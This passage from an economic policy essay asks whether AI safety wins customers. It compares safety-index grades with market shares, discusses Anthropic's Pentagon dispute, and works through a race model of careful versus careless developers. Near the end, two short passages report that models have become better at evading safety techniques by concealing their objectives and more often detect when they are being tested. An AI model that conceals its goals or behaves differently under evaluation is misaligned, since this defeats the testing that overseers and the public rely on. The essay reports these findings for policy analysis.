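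Testing the most powerful models for their developers is harder to turn into an export business. A shipowner can make admitting surveyors a condition of the order and go to another yard if refused, but few British customers are important enough to an American AI developer to demand access to an unreleased model. The developer can therefore decide which testers get access and what they see. DSIT names limited information about new models as one of the main obstacles for independent testers. There are also so few developers that losing one as a customer could ruin a small testing company.

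The British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has tested leading American developers' models before release. Its work shows that foreign developers will cooperate with a British organisation that has the right skills. But taxpayers fund the institute, so this doesn't show that developers would pay a private British company for the same work. If the institute tests models for free, it may even take some work away from private companies.

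The institute could also help private testers by training staff and publishing its methods. In 2024 DSIT planned for it to support research into assurance and help spread the results. Whether British companies benefit depends partly on how easily competitors abroad can use the same methods, and published methods are available to companies in any country.

An American classification society reports the largest share of ships on order in Chinese yards, so political rivalry need not rule out foreign customers. But a ship's plans are much less sensitive than the inner workings of a leading AI model, which a thief could copy in full. For that reason, American and Chinese developers, or their governments, may insist on domestic testers. British companies could then test those models only from outside, through the same connection that ordinary customers use. They could also serve the much larger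 number of organisations that need to know whether an AI system works safely in their own business.

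## AI developers: safety record and share of the market

The leading AI developers sell similar products, their customers can switch between them fairly easily, and outside experts have graded their safety practices. If buyers reward safety, the effect should be visible in this market.

Some people in the industry expect safety to help companies lead the market. Navrina Singh runs Credo AI, which helps businesses govern their use of AI and so gains when they worry about it. In Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race*, she argues that America can't compete with China if businesses and consumers don't trust America's safety framework. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, agrees that trust helps adoption and adds that testing is cheap. She estimates that a good set of tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191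 million Google spent to train its Gemini model. But both arguments are mainly about how much AI a country will use. A business that trusts AI still has to choose a developer, and it may choose the most capable or the cheapest.

Others fear that careful developers will lose ground to faster ones. The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) partly to counter competitive pressures that "may reward profits over safety". The State of AI reports that an employee who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation described the work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management remains voluntary. A developer that does less of it therefore usually breaks no law and may release its models sooner.

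Delay probably costs a developer more than Wilson's $235,000 testing bill. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $180 million a day, so the company takes in $235,000 in less than two minutes. If a week's delay cost it even 1 per cent of that week's revenue, it would lose about $13 million.

### Grades and market shares

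The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of whistleblowers and results on safety benchmarks. The experts chose their own weights, and the Institute averaged their grades.

The index relies mostly on public documents and on company statements that the Institute can't verify, so a developer can raise its grade by disclosing more. Some indicators also have little to do with what a customer would call safety, such as whether the company answered the Institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be made safe.

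Market share depends on what one counts. Ramp, an American company that manages business spending, publishes the proportion of its customers that pay each developer. Its data cover more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). In this measure, a company that pays $20 counts as much as one that pays $20 million, and many companies pay several developers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates each developer's share of the money that businesses spend on building models into their own software. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need more caution.

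| Developer | Safety grade (score) | Ramp customers paying it, October 2026 | Share of spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo, an Anthropic investor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 44.8% | 55% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 40.6% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | – | 9% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | – | – |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | – | – |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | 6.3% | – |
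| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – | – |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | – |

(Google DeepMind's spending share is for Google as a whole. Menlo gives all open-source models together 4 per cent of spending. The October figures come from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*; Kharazian is Ramp's economist.)

The three safest developers rank in the same order by safety and by spending, as one would expect if safety attracted customers. But two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six.

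The Ramp figures also show that many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies' shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent of customers, or half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both companies. This means a developer can gain share in this index without taking customers from its rival.

### Why businesses bought from Anthropic

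Fewer than 1 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4 per cent of customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year.

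The order of events supports the safety explanation better here than in gene synthesis, where the founders of the screening consortium were already major suppliers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and concern about safety was part of its brand well before it had many customers, so large sales can't have caused that original concern. But a years-old reputation doesn't explain why so many customers arrived in 2025 and 2026.

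Better coding tools explain the timing well. Menlo describes Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with limited human oversight. On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from such AI agents tripled in the week after the launch. (Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.) Sales of AI developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Kharazian's data, which come from a different source, also support this explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

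Spending is also very concentrated. One per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI earn from Ramp's customers, and most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Their engineers can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes code that works, but they have no comparable way to tell whether its developer would notice a dangerous capability before release.

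Low prices don't explain Anthropic's growth. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching between the two is easy. Anthropic's customers must have valued something enough to pay extra for it. That could include trust, but the payment records don't include customers' reasons for buying.

Anthropic's third quarter provides a rough test of whether capability or safety mattered more to its growth. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in three months, which Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, considers slow by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with others. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic had ranked first in the safety index in July, so its growth slowed even though its safety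 ranking had not fallen. Summer holidays may have contributed, and one quarter is a small sample, but this fits Menlo's conclusion that for now "money follows capability".

Safety could still have helped indirectly. If researchers prefer to work for a careful company, its reputation will attract talented people, who produce capable models. Safety and usefulness are also sometimes hard to separate. An agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files is both safer and more useful, and customers don't have to distinguish between the two when they pay for it.

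Government restrictions on a powerful model did Anthropic little visible harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days, citing national security. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers still rose by 1.4 percentage points in June and 1.1 in July. Customers could keep using its other models, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

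### How safe is the safety leader?

Anthropic's C+ makes it a safety leader only by comparison. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and the Institute specifically asks Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic was therefore relaxing one of its best-known commitments during its fastest growth. Few customers probably noticed, but it is hard to argue that they were rewarding strictness on this point.

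The reviewers also objected to what they called "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system but that the use hadn't violated the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

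Anthropic was unusually frank about danger in parts of its share prospectus, published in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they behave. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds more normal. If Anthropic had expected investors to value such sacrifices, it would have had good reason to advertise them.

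### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's ChatGPT has led among consumers since its launch in 2022. Families began suing long after that, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. Consumer shares are difficult to compare because developers publish user counts irregularly and define a user in different ways. Without a consistent monthly series, nobody can separate the lawsuits' effect on market share from that of new models and features.

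Customers may well respond weakly to these cases, even though the harm falls on them and their families and should matter to them much more than a distant pandemic matters to a DNA buyer. Most people who ask a chatbot for recipes or help with homework don't think of themselves as at risk. The allegations are also still before the courts, and Google faces similar claims, so a worried user can't be sure that Google's chatbot would be safer.

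OpenAI's safety grade fell from C+ in the winter of 2025 to C in the summer of 2026, while its share of Ramp's business customers rose from 32.3 per cent in April to 40.6 per cent in October. The lawsuits concern vulnerable individuals more than office software, so these figures are only weak evidence of how OpenAI's consumers reacted.

xAI is a more awkward case for anyone who thinks safety sells. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the index, and the Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) then recorded its fastest growth in a year, to 4 per cent of businesses in July. In October the company, by then called SpaceXAI, gained another 2.2 points and reached 6.3 per cent. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and an immense supply of computing power, and expects it to become a serious third competitor.

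xAI's grade may be poor partly because it didn't return the Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and the reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. Its business share is also still small, so a few thousand new customers can produce very fast growth. Even so, xAI grew faster with an F than either of the two companies with the best grades.

### Cheap Chinese models

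Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), these models appeal to American companies because they are much cheaper, customers can adapt them to their own work, and a company that controls its own copy can be more confident that nobody will use its data to train a competing product.

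The data assurance is a kind of safety that protects the buyer. The safety index, on which DeepSeek fails and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai get a D-, gives more weight to dangers that mostly threaten other people. American officials have also accused leading Chinese developers of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A company could believe the accusations and still conclude that running a model on its own computers is the best way to protect its secrets.

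Adoption is growing but remains limited. Ramp can't see downloads, so it counts businesses that pay for platforms serving many models, including Chinese ones. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses using such a platform rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.4 per cent in August. This measure can overstate adoption because the platforms also sell access to American models. It can also understate it, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay no platform.

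Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4 per cent of the platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic in June. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying business. They seem to use cheap models for simple jobs and expensive ones for difficult work. Ramp lists trust, along with products and distribution, among the advantages that American developers could use to defend their position, but doesn't estimate how much trust is worth.

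According to Menlo, open-source models, many of which are Chinese, account for 19 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of spending. If both figures cover the same market, a unit of usage costs about five and a half times as much on a closed model. Buyers still spend most of their money on closed models, so price isn't their only concern, but they are becoming more careful about it. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) fell by 41 per cent between March and early September, and some companies now set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff.

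Singh's argument about countries gets little support from any of this. Chinese developers are gaining American customers with much lower safety grades than their American rivals. Europe, which leads in regulating AI safety, is home to Mistral, the developer with the lowest grade of all. (European rules apply to every developer that sells there, so they give a European company no special reason to be safer.)

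### Limits on military use

In most of the earlier cases, a government that set conditions on its purchases favoured the stricter seller. The US government did the opposite with Anthropic in 2026. The company lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

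In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic therefore lost government business because of its limits. It is much harder to identify a contract it won because of them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the fight could seriously damage its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. If any private customers did hesitate, they were too few to stop its growth, since its share of Ramp's customers rose by more than ten percentage points between April and October. Some may even have admired the refusal, but better coding tools could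 easily have hidden any effect of the refusal, positive or negative.

The Pentagon regarded this safeguard as a defect. In the illustrative calculation at the start, its value to the buyer would be negative, so better information about it could only make a sale less likely. Other developers have noticed the demand for military work. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, gradually reversed earlier bans on such work, while xAI and Mistral were already seeking it.

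### A race between careful and careless developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends an earlier mathematical model of how competition can defeat careful developers. Two developers race to finish a powerful AI system, and the winner takes a prize worth B. A careful developer needs W months. A careless one works s times as fast, so it always beats a careful rival, but it runs a risk r of a disaster that destroys its winnings. Two developers of the same type are equally likely to win.

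The model averages each developer's expected winnings over the length of the race. If the prize is so large that the cost of safety measures hardly matters, the payoffs per month are:

- careful against careful: B ÷ 2W
- careful against careless: 0
- careless against careful: (1 − r) × s × B ÷ W
- careless against careless: (1 − r) × s × B ÷ 2W

Suppose the prize is 1,000, careful development takes 10 months, careless development takes 8 (so s is 1.25), and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.

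| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| Careless developer earns | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if both are careless, they earn 37.5 each, less than the 50 each they would earn if both were careful.

Bova and his co-authors then assume a larger population of companies that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. If half of them are careful, a careful company averages 25 and a careless one about 56, so carelessness spreads. Careful companies win out only if

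r > 1 − 1 ÷ 3s

which is 73 per cent in the example. But the companies would earn more in total by all being careful whenever r is greater than 1 − 1 ÷ s, or 20 per cent. For any risk between 20 and 73 per cent, competition therefore selects a strategy that leaves the companies themselves worse off. (*Both Eyes Open* prints both conditions the wrong way round for its own definition of risk, apparently by mistake. The versions here follow from the payoffs.)

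The more speed a company gains by being careless, the higher the risk of disaster must be for careful companies to win. If careless development were twice as fast, that risk would have to exceed 83 per cent. The model also assumes that a careless winner loses its whole prize in a disaster. If most of the harm fell on the public and the company kept some of its winnings, carelessness would remain profitable at even higher levels of risk.

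The real market differs from the model in ways that help careful developers. No single company has won the whole market so far, since half of the businesses that buy AI pay both of the leading companies. In the model, the careful developer is also slower by assumption, but Anthropic has had the best safety grade, a C+, and, for much of the past year, some of the most capable AI systems. Its example suggests that other strengths have been able to outweigh the speed gained by taking less care, at least when the careful developer takes only the modest care that earns a C+.

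The model does fit the developers' position on pausing fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers all depend on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to pause first. In the example, a developer that became careful alone would fall from 37.5 to zero, but if both became careful together, each would gain 12.5.

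A regulator can change the result by stopping every careless developer it catches, so that a careful rival wins instead. In the example, being careful and being careless are equally profitable when the chance of being caught is one in three. Either strategy then earns 50 against a careful rival and about 33 against a careless one. If the chance is higher, a developer earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does.

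Regulators also need the right incentives. Bova and colleagues consider a system in which developers must hire private regulators that the government licenses and helps to pay. If regulators were paid only for the violations they catch, one that deterred developers from committing any would earn nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money only when one misses a violation it should have caught. The government would then need enough expertise to discover what the regulator missed.

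Current audits may not catch enough safety problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and publication of any deeper ones. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has also become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested.

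Brundage and his co-authors, several of whom work for organisations that test or insure AI, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The best current practice reaches only the lowest. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second-lowest level for now, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet technically possible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. They also want governments to make audits a condition of public purchasing, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence.
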